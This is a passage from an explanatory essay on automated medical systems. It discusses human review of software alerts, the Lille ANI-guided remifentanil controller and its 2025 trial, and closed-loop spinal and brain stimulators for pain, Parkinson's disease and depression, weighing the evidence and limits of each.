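The difference between 57% and 40% could be due to chance. But the 40% can't be due to automation bias, because those doctors never saw the suggestion. The same conversation had led both the doctor and the software to the wrong conclusion. The researchers chose difficult cases, so the overlap between doctors' and software's errors may well be smaller in everyday practice.

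A review is much less useful when the reviewer makes the same errors as the detector. The detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity flagged 1,425 suicidal users and 9,985 others per million. If reviewers approve a message to a relative for 90% of the suicidal users, the result depends on how many messages they approve for the others. To illustrate this, the table uses the 40% and 57% from the Spanish study.

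| False flags that reviewers approve | Messages sent | Messages about a suicidal user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2,300 | 56% |
| 40% | 5,300 | 24% |
| 57% | 7,000 | 18% |
| All flags sent without review | 11,400 | 12.5% |

Only the reviewers in the top row reach the earlier 33% threshold for acting. A nurse who walks to the bedside is less likely to make the same mistakes as the software, because the nurse can see things a pulse sensor can't measure.

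### What changes when a recommendation becomes an action

Imagine a pulse-based pain monitor that recommends an opioid dose, which a nurse then gives. After an upgrade, a pump gives the dose instead, but the sensor, software and threshold stay the same.

When a machine acts automatically, no person independently checks its reading first. In the hospital pulse study, some recordings showed a pulse far slower than the patient's real one. A nurse arriving with a syringe could feel the patient's wrist or notice that the patient was already drowsy, but an automatic pump would have only the faulty reading.

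If an alert goes to a nurse who takes ten minutes to arrive, help comes too late for a patient in agony, but a 30-second fault in the signal will have passed. An automatic pump can respond to either within seconds, which is one reason regulators ask for better sensors in a closed loop than in a monitor.

The same error also repeats across everyone monitored. Nurses have different bad habits, so colleagues may notice when one of them treats patients differently from the rest. If the software mistakes the effect of a beta-blocker for comfort, it will undertreat every patient who takes one, in every hospital that uses it. Staff on the ward won't see an outlier because all the pumps behave alike.

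Acting automatically also changes the data. Suppose the monitor flags 100 patients, of whom 60 are in pain. If nurses check first, they will record 40 false flags. But if the pump gives all 100 patients an opioid and their readings then improve, the log will show 100 successful treatments. Opioids can alter the pulse signal whether or not the patient was in pain, so the 40 errors look the same as the 60 correct doses. Retraining the software on that log will teach it to repeat the errors.

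Finally, staff may lose the skill to take over. The evidence is mixed and comes from AI that helps doctors spot growths during colonoscopy. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and found no significant loss of skill. But the doctors in both studies kept doing colonoscopies themselves, whereas a nurse whose ward has a dosing pump stops choosing doses, and may next have to choose one when the pump has failed on a difficult patient.

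### How a system becomes automatic without anyone deciding it

In that example, somebody could at least question the decision to upgrade. A system can also become automatic in practice while a person still has to approve each action. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes hypothetical software that sorts students' requests for support, assigns each a priority and drafts a reply. A member of staff sees a summary and can approve, edit or refer the case. If the summary leaves out something important and dozens of cases are waiting, approving is still the quickest way to clear them.

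*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work. A nurse who can accept a dose with one tap but must write a reason to refuse it is in the same position.

tianpan.co (2026) describes an extreme case from health insurance in which doctors signed off on the denial of more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. No one can read a medical record in that time, so in practice the software was making the decisions.

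Approval rates are harder to interpret than review times. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers that some patients break down slowly for genetic reasons. Doctors accepted 96% of the alerts in emergency care and 43% in rheumatology. The emergency doctors may have accepted alerts carelessly, or the rheumatologists may have known their patients better. Some of the overrides look deliberate, because doctors accepted 40% of alerts for patients who had used such a drug before, compared with 96% for the rest (calculated from the totals).

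Staff can also come to dismiss every alert out of habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, and that overriding can become automatic. Staff will probably get into the habit of approving or dismissing depending on which takes less effort.

Somebody who knows how often the software is wrong can still use the approval rate to spot when staff's checks have stopped working. If 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and staff approve 97, they are catching at most three of the ten. A hospital can measure directly how many errors staff catch by adding known errors to a training version of the system, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms. It should also record how long staff spend on each decision and their reasons for refusals. If they spend less time or give fewer reasons,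 the hospital should treat that as a change to the system that needs its own approval.

### Asking the person

A conscious adult can often settle the matter by answering a question such as "Do you want something for the pain?" Answering takes a few seconds and draws on information that no sensor, nurse or reviewer has. Clinicians already check some alerts this way. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time. In 22.7% of all cases they chose to repeat the measurement, and in 14.4% they chose to talk to the patient. Both responses were recorded as overrides, although a good second test would involve these same steps.

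Many hospitals let patients give themselves opioids by pressing a button that releases a small, fixed dose, with a minimum interval between doses. A patient who becomes too drowsy to press the button gets no more of the drug. Software that pressed the button for the patient would remove this protection.

A machine that tells a patient "You appear to be in pain" before asking whether they are may influence the answer, so it should ask first. It also can't ask every time it detects possible pain. The pulse monitor described earlier would raise about 20 flags an hour if it checked every minute on a patient who is in pain 10% of the time, and that many questions would be intolerable, especially at night.

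The designer must also decide what the system should do when a person doesn't answer. A silent patient may be asleep or dangerously sedated, so the system should call a nurse and not give another dose. If a driver doesn't answer, the car should start to slow down.

Asking people how they feel fails when they can't answer, as with deep sedation, infancy or advanced dementia. It is also less reliable when they have a reason to hide the truth. A suicidal user may fear a police visit, and a lorry driver may fear losing a day's pay. People may also misjudge their own state, as drowsy people often do.

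An unreliable answer can still be useful. Suppose the chatbot asks users flagged by the 99% detector, 12.5% of whom are suicidal, whether they are suicidal. If 40% of the suicidal users admit it and 2% of the others say yes by mistake or as a joke, a yes raises the probability to 74%. A no lowers it only to 8%, which, with the values used earlier, is still just above the 7% needed to alert a reviewer who responds quickly. The software should therefore give a yes a great deal of weight, but should not drop the case because of a no.

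A right to stop the action gives the person a check of their own even if the system never asks. It requires several things:

- The person knows that the system is running and what it may do, and gets a warning early enough to respond.
- The means of stopping it works in the state the system is looking for. A patient in severe pain can press a large button but may not be able to find a setting in a menu.
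- The stop takes effect whatever the estimate is. Software that treats a refusal as further evidence of distress has removed the right.
- Something safe happens next. Cutting off an opioid abruptly can leave a patient in agony, so a stop should also call a nurse.
- Someone else, such as the anaesthetist during surgery, can stop the system when the person can't.

The right to refuse help has limits, because a person in danger may refuse help they would later be glad of. When there is time, sending the refusal to a trained reviewer is a reasonable compromise. The machine does not overrule the person, and the reviewer can still respond if the danger seems real.

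### Whether a weak human check is worth having

Critics argue that a nominal human check mainly shifts blame to the person who approves the machine's action. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the responsibility for a machine's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A nurse who approves 300 doses a shift can't examine each one, but the nurse's name is on the record when one does harm. The hospital and the manufacturer then have less reason to fix the software.

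A nominal check can also make people trust a system more than they should. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which people could hand a prediction task to an algorithm or to an equally accurate human. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. This option also made them more confident in their predictions, but the article's subtitle reports "decreasing accuracy".

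One reason to keep even a weak human check is that some errors are obvious at a glance. A device that acted automatically on every rhythm alarm Drew and colleagues checked would have treated patients for about 11,250 false alarms. Nurses who saw a patient brushing their teeth knew that the patient's heart had not stopped. Nurses' filtering is imperfect, and Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after repeated low heart rate alarms that no one on the unit remembered hearing. But nurses do pick out many of the alarms that matter. In the larger Philadelphia study, according to HealthDay, they responded to the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average.

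Human review can be worthwhile even if it almost never changes a decision. Suppose that one recommended dose in 10,000 is large enough to kill, and that each death counts as 10,000 units of harm. If a quick review imposes a burden equal to 0.1 units and catches half of the lethal doses, reviewing 10,000 doses adds 1,000 units of burden and prevents 5,000 units of harm on average. The reviewer will approve more than 99.99% of the doses and will therefore seem to be approving them without checking.

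The critics are mostly right about subtle errors, such as a pain estimate that is somewhat too high, because a hurried reviewer can't detect them. The defenders are right about gross errors if the reviewer has time to look and can see something the software can't. Neither condition holds at 1.2 seconds per case. If the designer can foresee a gross error, such as a tenfold overdose, a fixed limit in the pump will catch it every time, while a tired nurse might miss it.

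## Limit what the system can do: automatic opioid dosing in surgery

ANI-REMI-LOOP, the remifentanil controller at the University Hospital of Lille, acts on an uncertain estimate. It depends on a fixed dose limit and other restrictions to keep mistakes small. Its designers have published its rules, and Hureau and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial.

### How the index turns heartbeats into a number

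The Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI) depends on a link between breathing and the heart. Each time a ventilator inflates the lungs, the parasympathetic system briefly eases its brake on the heart, which speeds up slightly and then slows again. Nociception weakens this rhythm. Hureau (2021), in *Administration automatisée de rémifentanil guidée par l’Analgésie Nociception Index*, a medical thesis written while the trial was still running, sets out the calculation:

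1. The monitor finds each heartbeat on the electrocardiogram (ECG) and records the intervals between beats over 64 seconds.
2. It subtracts the average interval, which leaves only the variation, and divides the result by the overall size of that variation.
3. It filters out everything except rhythms of 0.15 to 0.5 cycles per second, equivalent to 9 to 30 breaths a minute.
4. It splits the 64 seconds into four equal parts. In each part it measures the area between a line joining the peaks of the wave and a line joining the troughs.
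5. It converts the smallest of the four areas into the index:

ANI = 100 × (5.1 × smallest area + 1.2) ÷ 12.8

The ANI is 49 when the smallest area is 1 and 89 when it is 2. Because of the second step, the index reflects how much of the variation follows the breathing rhythm, not how large the variation is.

The formula is not calibrated to a known amount of nociception. *Intraoperative Assessment of Surgical Stress Response Using Nociception Monitor under General Anesthesia* notes that there is no standard for the least or most nociception possible under anaesthesia, so manufacturers set their scales by convenience and experience. It adds that some of these monitors are probably more sensitive to nociception than heart rate or blood pressure, but no more specific to it.

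The lower limit of 50 is also a compromise. Hureau describes a study of knee replacements in which Mathieu Jeanne and colleagues compared the ANI with patients' heart rate and blood pressure reactions. A cut-off of 63 caught 80% of the reactions with a specificity of 95%. A cut-off of 49 gave no false alarms but missed 40% of the reactions. Hureau and colleagues disclose that Jeanne advises and owns shares in MDoloris, the company that sells the monitor.

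### When anaesthetists follow the monitor

Automating opioid dosing would have a good case if following the index helped anaesthetists choose better doses. Three reviews have compared monitor-guided dosing with usual care. *Does nociception monitor-guided anesthesia affect opioid consumption?* (Meijer, Niesters and colleagues, 2019) covered 12 trials, *Nociception monitors vs. standard practice for titration of opioid administration* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2022) covered 21, and *Comparison of different monitors for measurement of nociception during general anaesthesia* (Snoek, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024) covered 38. The table gives their findings on how much opioid patients received during surgery.

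| Monitor | What it measures | Meijer and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Snoek and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANI | Heart rate variability | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Surgical Pleth Index | Timing and strength of the pulse | Less opioid | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Nociception Level (NOL) | Heart rate and its variability, pulse strength, sweating | Less opioid (one trial) | Less opioid | No clear difference |
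| Pupillometry | Width of the pupil | Less opioid (one trial) | Less opioid | Less opioid |

Results differ between trials even for the same monitor. Meijer and colleagues found six trials of the Surgical Pleth Index. Opioid use was 23% to 30% lower with the monitor in three trials, no different in two and 12% higher in one. The patients who received more opioid had slightly less pain afterwards, so a lower dose is not necessarily better.

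Malachauskiene, Bhavsar and colleagues found the same trade-off in 58 women having breast surgery (*Influence of Nociception Level Monitor (NOL)-Guided Analgesic Delivery on Perioperative Course*, 2024). Women in the NOL-guided group received a median of 0.9 mg of remifentanil, compared with 1.35 mg with usual care. But by the monitor's scale, they had inadequate pain relief for 10% of the operation, compared with 7% with usual care. The monitor classified both groups as having too much pain relief for about two-thirds of the operation, so following it did little to bring patients into its target range.

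*Decision Support Tools for Adjusting Perioperative Opioid Dosing*, by Sunde, Rasmussen and colleagues, found that monitor-guided dosing had no significant effect on pain, opioid use or opioid side effects in the 24 hours after surgery. It excluded studies of drugs used only during surgery, such as remifentanil, so its result applies only indirectly to the Lille controller. Mogianos and Persson (2026), in *The role of intraoperative real-time nociceptive monitoring in individualised anaesthesia and analgesia*, conclude that current monitors are "adjuncts rather than standalone tools", but an automatic pump relies on the index far more than an anaesthetist who consults it does.

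### The rules in the Lille controller

ANI-REMI-LOOP follows a list of if-then rules instead of a trained model. The anaesthetist controls the pump while putting the patient to sleep and switches to automatic mode when surgery begins. In automatic mode, two safety rules come before all others. The first stops the infusion if systolic blood pressure falls below 80 mmHg or heart rate falls below 45 beats per minute. The second reduces the infusion rate if systolic pressure is below 100 mmHg and lower than at the previous reading. It cuts the rate by a fraction equal to the drop in pressure since the previous reading, divided by the difference between that reading and 80 mmHg.

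If neither applies, the software uses the ANI. Rates are in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

- If the 120-second average is below 50 and falling steeply, it gives a ten-second burst. The extra rate is twice the current rate plus 0.0375.
- If the 240-second average is below 62.5 and falling steeply, it raises the rate by 0.01.
- If the 240-second average is between 62.5 and 75 and not falling steeply, or above 75 and still rising, it lowers the rate by 0.01.
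- It does not use the ANI to lower the rate below 0.1 or raise it above 1.2.
- It waits 10 seconds after each change and 30 seconds after each burst.

The ceiling of 1.2 is a weak limit, because it is nearly ten times the median dose in the trial. The small steps and pauses are a stronger limit, because raising the rate from 0.1 to 1.2 would take more than 18 minutes, which gives the anaesthetist time to notice. The ceiling also doesn't apply to bursts, and the published rules set no limit on the total dose. A burst adds only about 0.04 micrograms per kilogram at a rate of 0.1, but ten times as much at 1.2.

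The rules also favour giving too little opioid over too much. The software lowers the rate whenever the index is comfortably within its range, but raises it only while the index is falling steeply, so a patient whose index stays at 40 gets no increase.

### An invented episode

Suppose a patient is receiving 0.10 when the surgeon starts to cut away burned skin. The table follows the rules from that moment.

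| Time | Reading | Response | Rate afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 240-second average is 60 and steady | None | 0.10 |
| 40 s | 120-second average is 46 and falling steeply | Ten-second burst, then a 30-second pause | 0.10 |
| 80 to 110 s | 240-second average is 54 and falling steeply | Four increases, ten seconds apart | 0.14 |
| 2 min | 240-second average is 48 and nearly steady | None | 0.14 |
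| 5 min | Cutting has stopped; 240-second average is 66 and rising | Two decreases, ten seconds apart | 0.12 |
| 5 min 20 s | Systolic pressure is 96, down from 104 | Cut by one-third | 0.08 |
| 8 min | Systolic pressure is 78 | Stop | 0 |

The one-third cut is the drop of 8 divided by the gap of 24 between 104 and 80, assuming the software applies the rule once per blood pressure reading. According to Hureau, the software restarts the drug after a stop only when systolic pressure exceeds 85. The gap between 80 and 85 keeps the pump from repeatedly switching on and off around a single value. The thesis also gives a simpler rule for falling pressure, in which the software cuts the rate to its minimum below 90, so anyone copying the design should check which version the trial used.

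The episode also gives an idea of how much unneeded drug a false reading would lead the system to give. Suppose electrical noise caused the fall in the index and the patient needed no extra drug. The burst and the four increases would have added less than 0.2 micrograms per kilogram by the time the blood pressure rule took over, under a fifth of the single dose that patients in the automatic group received at the start of anaesthesia. Limits like these make H, the harm of acting on a false case in the threshold formula, small, so the system can act on a less certain estimate.

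### The 2025 trial

Hureau and colleagues randomly assigned 26 burn patients to automatic dosing and 26 to manual dosing. All were having surgery to remove damaged skin and replace it with grafts. This surgery is a demanding test of a dosing system because short periods of intense nociception alternate with periods of almost none.

| | Manual | Automatic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median remifentanil dose (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.152 | 0.125 |
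| Median number of rate changes | 7 | 57 |
| Median time with the 240-second average between 50 and 70 | 46% | 46% |
| Patients with a heart rate or blood pressure disturbance | 8 | 12 |
| Median time in disturbance, among those patients only | 19.4% | 4.2% |
| Median morphine dose in the two hours after surgery | 10 mg | 10 mg |

The automatic group's median dose was 17.8% lower, and its pain scores after surgery were similar. The researchers had the impression that the reduction "may be clinically irrelevant".

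Anaesthetists interrupted the automatic mode in nine of the 26 patients, once in five and twice in four, to give an extra dose when a patient reacted to the surgery. This was partly because the automatic mode had no button for an extra dose, according to Hureau's thesis, so anaesthetists had to switch to manual, give the dose and switch back. But they also wanted much more drug than the software was giving. The manual dose was 0.5 micrograms per kilogram, about 12 times as much as an automatic burst at the lowest rate. A limit that makes false readings harmless also prevents the machine from treating a strong reaction by itself.

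### Why the result is weaker than it looks

Anaesthetists in the manual group were also following the ANI, so the trial compared two ways of using the index and can't show whether using it helps. The reviews of ANI-guided dosing give little reason to assume that it does.

Besides who controlled the pump, the groups differed in their dosing rules. Anaesthetists in the manual group raised their target concentration in steps of 1 or 2 nanograms per millilitre but lowered it in steps of 0.5 or 1, whereas the software lowered the dose more quickly than it raised it. This difference may account for some of the 17.8%. The groups also received different starting doses, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the totals include them.

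The software made eight times as many adjustments as the anaesthetists but kept the index between 50 and 70 for no more of the operation. Hureau and colleagues found this surprising. The result suggests that the extra adjustments achieved little by the controller's own measure.

The most striking result, 4.2% of the time in disturbance against 19.4%, needs the most caution because it leaves out every patient who had no disturbance, and the automatic group had fewer such patients. If the researchers had included all 26 patients in each group, both medians would have been zero, because more than half of each group had no disturbance. Individual disturbances were shorter with automatic dosing, at a median of one minute against two, but according to Hureau, the anaesthetist responsible for recording them knew which group the patient was in.

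Two of the people running the trial also had a stake in the result. Julien De Jonckheere, an engineer who helped develop the controller, stood by in case it malfunctioned, and Jeanne was one of the two anaesthetists. Hureau and colleagues disclose that both men advise MDoloris and own shares in it. Both are also named on a patent filing for a device of this kind. In a company announcement carried by Med-Tech News, Jeanne calls the system a "world first". The announcement also says that it "detects the pain phenomenon", which confuses pain with nociception. These ties don't mean that the results are wrong, but a team without them should repeat the trial at another hospital.

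The trial was also too small to rule out uncommon failures. Hureau and colleagues reported no software malfunctions in 26 automatic cases, but a true malfunction rate as high as 11% would still be compatible with that result.

The trial also did not include the patients whose index readings were most likely to be misleading, such as those with pacemakers or abnormal heart rhythms. Hureau's thesis lists other possible causes of misleading readings, including a transplanted heart, atropine-type drugs and electrical noise from surgical instruments. When surgeons stop the heart during cardiac surgery, the index collapses, and the software could respond by giving opioid that the patient does not need. Hureau proposes a compulsory on-screen check of the patient's history, medicines and type of surgery before anyone can use the controller. A hospital that skipped this check could not rely on the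 trial's safety results.

### Which limits are worth copying

The controller's best protection is that its safety rules respond to a measurable harm, such as low blood pressure, rather than to an internal state that has to be inferred. The rules can only reduce or stop the drug, so a falsely low pressure reading might leave a patient with too little opioid, but it can't cause an overdose.

A safety measurement should come from a different sensor than the estimate it checks, but only one of Lille's two safety measurements does. The heart rate and the ANI both come from the ECG, so a loose electrode could corrupt both at once. The blood pressure cuff is separate, but the software relies on its last reading until it inflates again. Nociception can also hide an overdose by keeping blood pressure up. In the invented episode, the pressure fell only after the cutting had stopped, when the extra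 opioid was already in the patient's body. Measuring blood pressure continuously through a line in an artery could be a stronger safeguard, though inserting the line carries its own risks.

Remifentanil suits this design because its effects fade within minutes once the pump stops. But Hureau describes how the drug can flow backwards into a bag of intravenous fluid if the line has no one-way valve. If someone then runs the fluid in quickly, the patient may receive the drug all at once, possibly after surgery has ended. Software rules can't prevent this, so the limits have to cover the tubing as well.

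The feedback protects against some mistakes. If a nurse dilutes the drug too much, the index should fall and the software should raise the rate, even without data on the actual concentration. But it would respond in much the same way if the line had come loose and the drug wasn't reaching the patient, so a person still has to check the connection.

Supervision works here because an anaesthetist is in the room and can watch the screen. The rules are also simple enough that the anaesthetist can predict what the pump should do next and notice when it does something else. A more accurate model might be harder to supervise if nobody could follow it.

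### Why this does not carry over to a ward

Opioids can stop people breathing. Every patient in the Lille trial was on a ventilator, so the controller did not need to guard against this, and none of its safety rules is based on breathing. If a pump used the same rules for an awake patient on a ward, who has no ventilator, it could keep infusing an opioid while the patient's breathing slowed, as long as blood pressure and heart rate stayed above their lower limits.

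The index could lead the software to give more opioid to a patient whose breathing the drug has already slowed. The index counts only rhythms equivalent to at least 9 breaths a minute. If an opioid slowed a patient's breathing to 8 breaths a minute, the main breathing rhythm would fall outside that range and the index would probably drop. The software would treat a steep enough drop as nociception and give more opioid, which could slow breathing further. The trial could not have revealed this problem, because ventilators set the patients' breathing rate, starting at 12 breaths a minute.

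Awake patients also talk, move and worry, which can alter the index without any change in pain. Most of them could say how much pain they are in if someone asked.

A ward would also lack most of the other protections. Patients there usually receive longer-acting opioids such as morphine, whose effects can last for hours after a pump stops. They have no anaesthetist at the bedside, and a nurse may take ten minutes to answer an alarm.

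Intensive care falls between the two. Hum, Christophides and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The validity and applications of the analgesia nociception index* that the ANI may be useful there. Many patients there are on ventilators, but many also have abnormal heart rhythms or receive drugs that act on the heart and blood vessels. An intensive care unit would therefore need its own trial, with a safety measurement that those drugs don't distort, before letting a pump act on the index.

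## Account for feedback and drift: implanted stimulators for pain and mood

The Lille controller runs for the length of an operation, with an anaesthetist in the room. An implanted stimulator can run for years in someone's home and act hundreds of times a day without the person noticing. Researchers call several of these implants "closed-loop" treatments for pain, but the term covers two kinds of device. Some measure how nerves respond to the device's own pulses. Others estimate how much pain or depression the person feels, and stimulate when the estimate is high.

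### Spinal stimulators that measure a nerve response

Spinal cord stimulation treats chronic back and leg pain with electrical pulses from a lead placed next to the cord. When a patient coughs or arches their back, the cord can shift towards the lead, making a previously comfortable pulse too strong. *History of SCS and patient-focused innovations* explains that earlier devices used motion sensors to adjust for sitting or walking, but the sensors could not detect a laugh or a cough.

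Newer devices measure the evoked compound action potential, the combined electrical signal that nerve fibres produce when a pulse activates them. *Closed-loop SCS and sensing* describes a control rule in which the device strengthens the next pulse if the response to the last one was too small, and quickly weakens it if the response was too large. At 50 pulses a second, the device makes this comparison more than four million times a day, so nobody could approve each adjustment.

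This loop does not estimate pain. If a patient's pain doubled while they sat still, the nerve response would stay the same and so would the stimulation. A clinician first uses the patient's own report to set a target nerve response, and the software then keeps the nerve response close to that target.

The Evoke trial tested whether this steadier dose relieves more pain. According to *Proceedings of the Ninth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, researchers randomly assigned 134 patients to closed-loop stimulation or to a fixed output that patients could adjust by hand. Neither the patients nor the researchers assessing them were supposed to know who had which. The main measure of success was a reduction of at least half in overall back and leg pain. *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms of Spinal Cord Stimulation* gives the results through 36 months:

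| | Closed loop | Fixed output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with at least 50% pain relief | 77.6% | 49.3% |
| Patients with at least 80% pain relief | 49.3% | 31.3% |
| Time with the nerve response in the therapeutic range | About 94% | 46% |

Both groups received real stimulation, so a placebo response can't easily explain the difference between them, although patients who felt a jolt whenever they coughed may have guessed their group. The trial had no sham group, so it can't show how much of the relief came from stimulation itself. But it gives good evidence for automating this particular adjustment, because the machine controls something it can measure.

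### Parkinson's disease, where others can see the result

Deep brain stimulation sends pulses through thin leads implanted in the brain. In Parkinson's disease it usually runs continuously. Adaptive versions adjust stimulation in response to the beta rhythm, a pattern of brain activity that tends to strengthen when medication wears off and movement becomes slow and stiff. A single-threshold mode responds rapidly to short bursts of beta activity, while a dual-threshold mode adjusts the current more gradually, using an upper and a lower limit.

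ADAPT-PD was the first large test of a commercial adaptive system at home. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* reports that 68 people already receiving continuous stimulation entered the trial, 30 took part in a randomised comparison of the two adaptive modes, and 40 continued to a follow-up of about ten months. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* reports that people left the trial if their brain signal was too weak or too contaminated by electrical artefacts, or if they could tolerate neither mode. The results therefore describe people whose signal was good enough to use.

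Participants did not know which adaptive mode they were receiving, but *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* notes that the comparisons with continuous stimulation were unblinded. Hopes for the new setting could therefore have influenced the reported improvements. The FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive system for Parkinson's disease in February 2025.

The added benefit over continuous stimulation may be modest. In another study in the same proceedings, adaptive stimulation did about as well as continuous stimulation for walking problems. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* followed eight patients at home, again without blinding. Their well-being improved on average, and three patients each improved clearly. Six of the eight chose to keep the adaptive mode.

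Devices that respond to pain or low mood lack two advantages of devices that treat Parkinson's disease. The first is that a Parkinson's patient's movement can reveal when the device has made a mistake, because a neurologist can watch the patient walk or tap their fingers, and a motion sensor can record tremor. In the study of eight patients, electrical artefacts sometimes caused the device to adjust wrongly, and the clinicians had to reprogram it. The second advantage is an obvious fallback mode, the safe state a closed-loop device enters when it detects a fault, because continuous stimulation already works for these patients.

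### Learning one person's pain signal

*First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers* (Shirvalkar, Prosky and colleagues, 2023) reports on four people with severe nerve pain. Three had pain after a stroke and one had phantom limb pain. Surgeons placed electrodes in two frontal areas of the brain, the anterior cingulate cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex. Over several months at home, the patients rated their pain two to eight times a day while the implant recorded their brain activity.

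The researchers measured how strong the brain's rhythms were at different frequencies in each 30-second recording. They divided each patient's ratings into "high" and "low" at that patient's median, then trained a separate model for each patient to tell the two apart. They tested each model on recordings it had not been trained on.

The best models scored between 0.67 and 0.85 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random high-pain recording above a random low-pain one. Guessing would score 0.5. Sensitivity ranged from 62% to 84% and specificity from 56% to 82%. Between 83% and 93% of the high-pain results were correct, partly because most of the recordings were high-pain ones. If only half had been, at most 82% of those results would have been correct, even with the highest sensitivity and specificity in those ranges.

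The patients' average pain rating was 7.8 out of 10, so a device that switched off during "low" pain could leave someone untreated at a 7. The models mostly failed to predict the exact 0-to-10 score, so they can't be used to match the current to the pain. Shirvalkar and colleagues add that the models may have detected something that accompanies pain, such as arousal or attention.

*Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain*, from Shirvalkar's group in 2025, goes beyond the detection tested in that study and reports a trial of a device that acts on the pain it detects. Six people spent ten days in hospital with temporary electrodes while researchers looked for places where stimulation relieved their pain. Five improved enough to receive permanent implants. The team trained a pain detector for each of them and programmed the device to stimulate in response to it, with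 adjustments for sleep. In a double-blind crossover, each patient received closed-loop and sham stimulation at different times, and the closed-loop stimulation relieved pain better. The benefit lasted up to three and a half years.

Two participants had serious complications from surgery, according to Hoodline's *UCSF Brain Implant Trial Stuns Pain Docs With Big Relief* (2026). A single burst of current based on a wrong estimate may do little harm, but a patient has to accept the risk of brain surgery before the device can make any estimate.

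### One woman's depression and 300 bursts a day

Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, treated a 36-year-old woman whose depression had not responded to several drug combinations or electroconvulsive therapy. She completed 335 sets of symptom ratings over ten days with temporary electrodes. The team found that her symptoms were worse when gamma activity, a fast brain rhythm, was stronger in her amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in emotion.

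Gamma activity alone separated high from low symptoms with 77% accuracy across 35 recordings, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 88%. Surgeons then implanted a permanent device with one lead in the amygdala to detect this activity and another in a region involved in reward, where stimulation had improved the patient's mood. Whenever gamma activity crossed a threshold, the device delivered a six-second burst of stimulation that she could not feel.

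The patient's daily ratings improved by the morning after treatment began. Her score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days, and some months later it was below 10, which counts as remission. But the comparison of the weeks before and after treatment used only two or three ratings from before and about 30 from after, and the researchers designed the study to show feasibility.

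It is also unclear how much the timing mattered. The number of threshold crossings in ten minutes predicted her symptom state with 87% accuracy, but the device responded to each crossing rather than to the ten-minute count. It detected an average of 468 crossings a day, and the team capped treatment at 300 bursts a day so that evening stimulation would not disturb her sleep. At that rate, the device would reach the cap on most days and deliver the same 30 minutes of stimulation whether the day was bad or ordinary. The detector would then affect when she received bursts more than how many.

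Such a cap is still a sensible limit, like the small dose steps in Lille, but it makes the treatment closer to a fixed daily dose than the term "closed loop" suggests.

### Sham treatment, and what it can test

Earlier trials give good reason to distrust impressive results from unblinded treatment. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* cites a study in which more than 80% of patients with depression responded to six months of open-label stimulation of the subcallosal cingulate, a brain region. In *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, Krystal, Chang and colleagues report that when stimulation of the same region was tested against sham in 90 patients, 20% responded to active stimulation and 17% to sham. Expectation and intensive care from a research team may account for much of the higher response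 rate in the open-label study, though the studies also differed in length and patients.

Krystal and colleagues, who run the trial that included Scangos's patient, argue plausibly that earlier trials failed because everyone received stimulation in the same place, all day. But her stimulation site was in a region where stimulation had failed in another trial they describe, with 20% of patients responding to active stimulation and 14% to sham. If the treatment caused her recovery, the choice of region alone can't explain it.

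Pain has a similar history. Shirvalkar told the Oman Observer (*Treating chronic pain is hard. An experimental approach shows promise*) that deep brain stimulation was briefly approved for chronic pain about 40 years ago. The approval was withdrawn after inconsistent results, and some patients' relief did not last.

A sham period lets researchers compare the effect of treatment with the effect of expecting it, and a crossover suits personalised implants because each patient serves as their own control. The choice of sham determines what the trial can show. Pain News Network's *Experimental Brain Implant Gives Long-Term Relief from Chronic Pain* describes the sham in the 2025 pain trial as stimulation away from the best location. Better results than this sham show that stimulation in the chosen place helped, but a device that stimulated the same place on a timer might have worked just as well.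 UCSF had listed conventional open-loop stimulation, which does not respond to brain signals, as another possible comparison.

The depression trial includes a stricter test. In one arm, according to Power, a sham biomarker that does not track the patient's symptoms switches on the stimulation. If patients do no better when the real biomarker controls the timing, the mood detector adds nothing and the surgeon could leave out the sensing lead. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression (PReSiDio)* lists the trial as still enrolling.

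Crossover trials can also mislead if the benefit of one period carries over into the next. In a Shanghai trial described in *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, 26 patients with depression received at least six months of open-label stimulation, then two weeks of active treatment and two weeks of sham in random order. If a patient's improvement lasts two weeks after stimulation stops, sham will look as good as treatment. Longer sham periods reduce this problem, but they leave severely depressed people untreated for longer.

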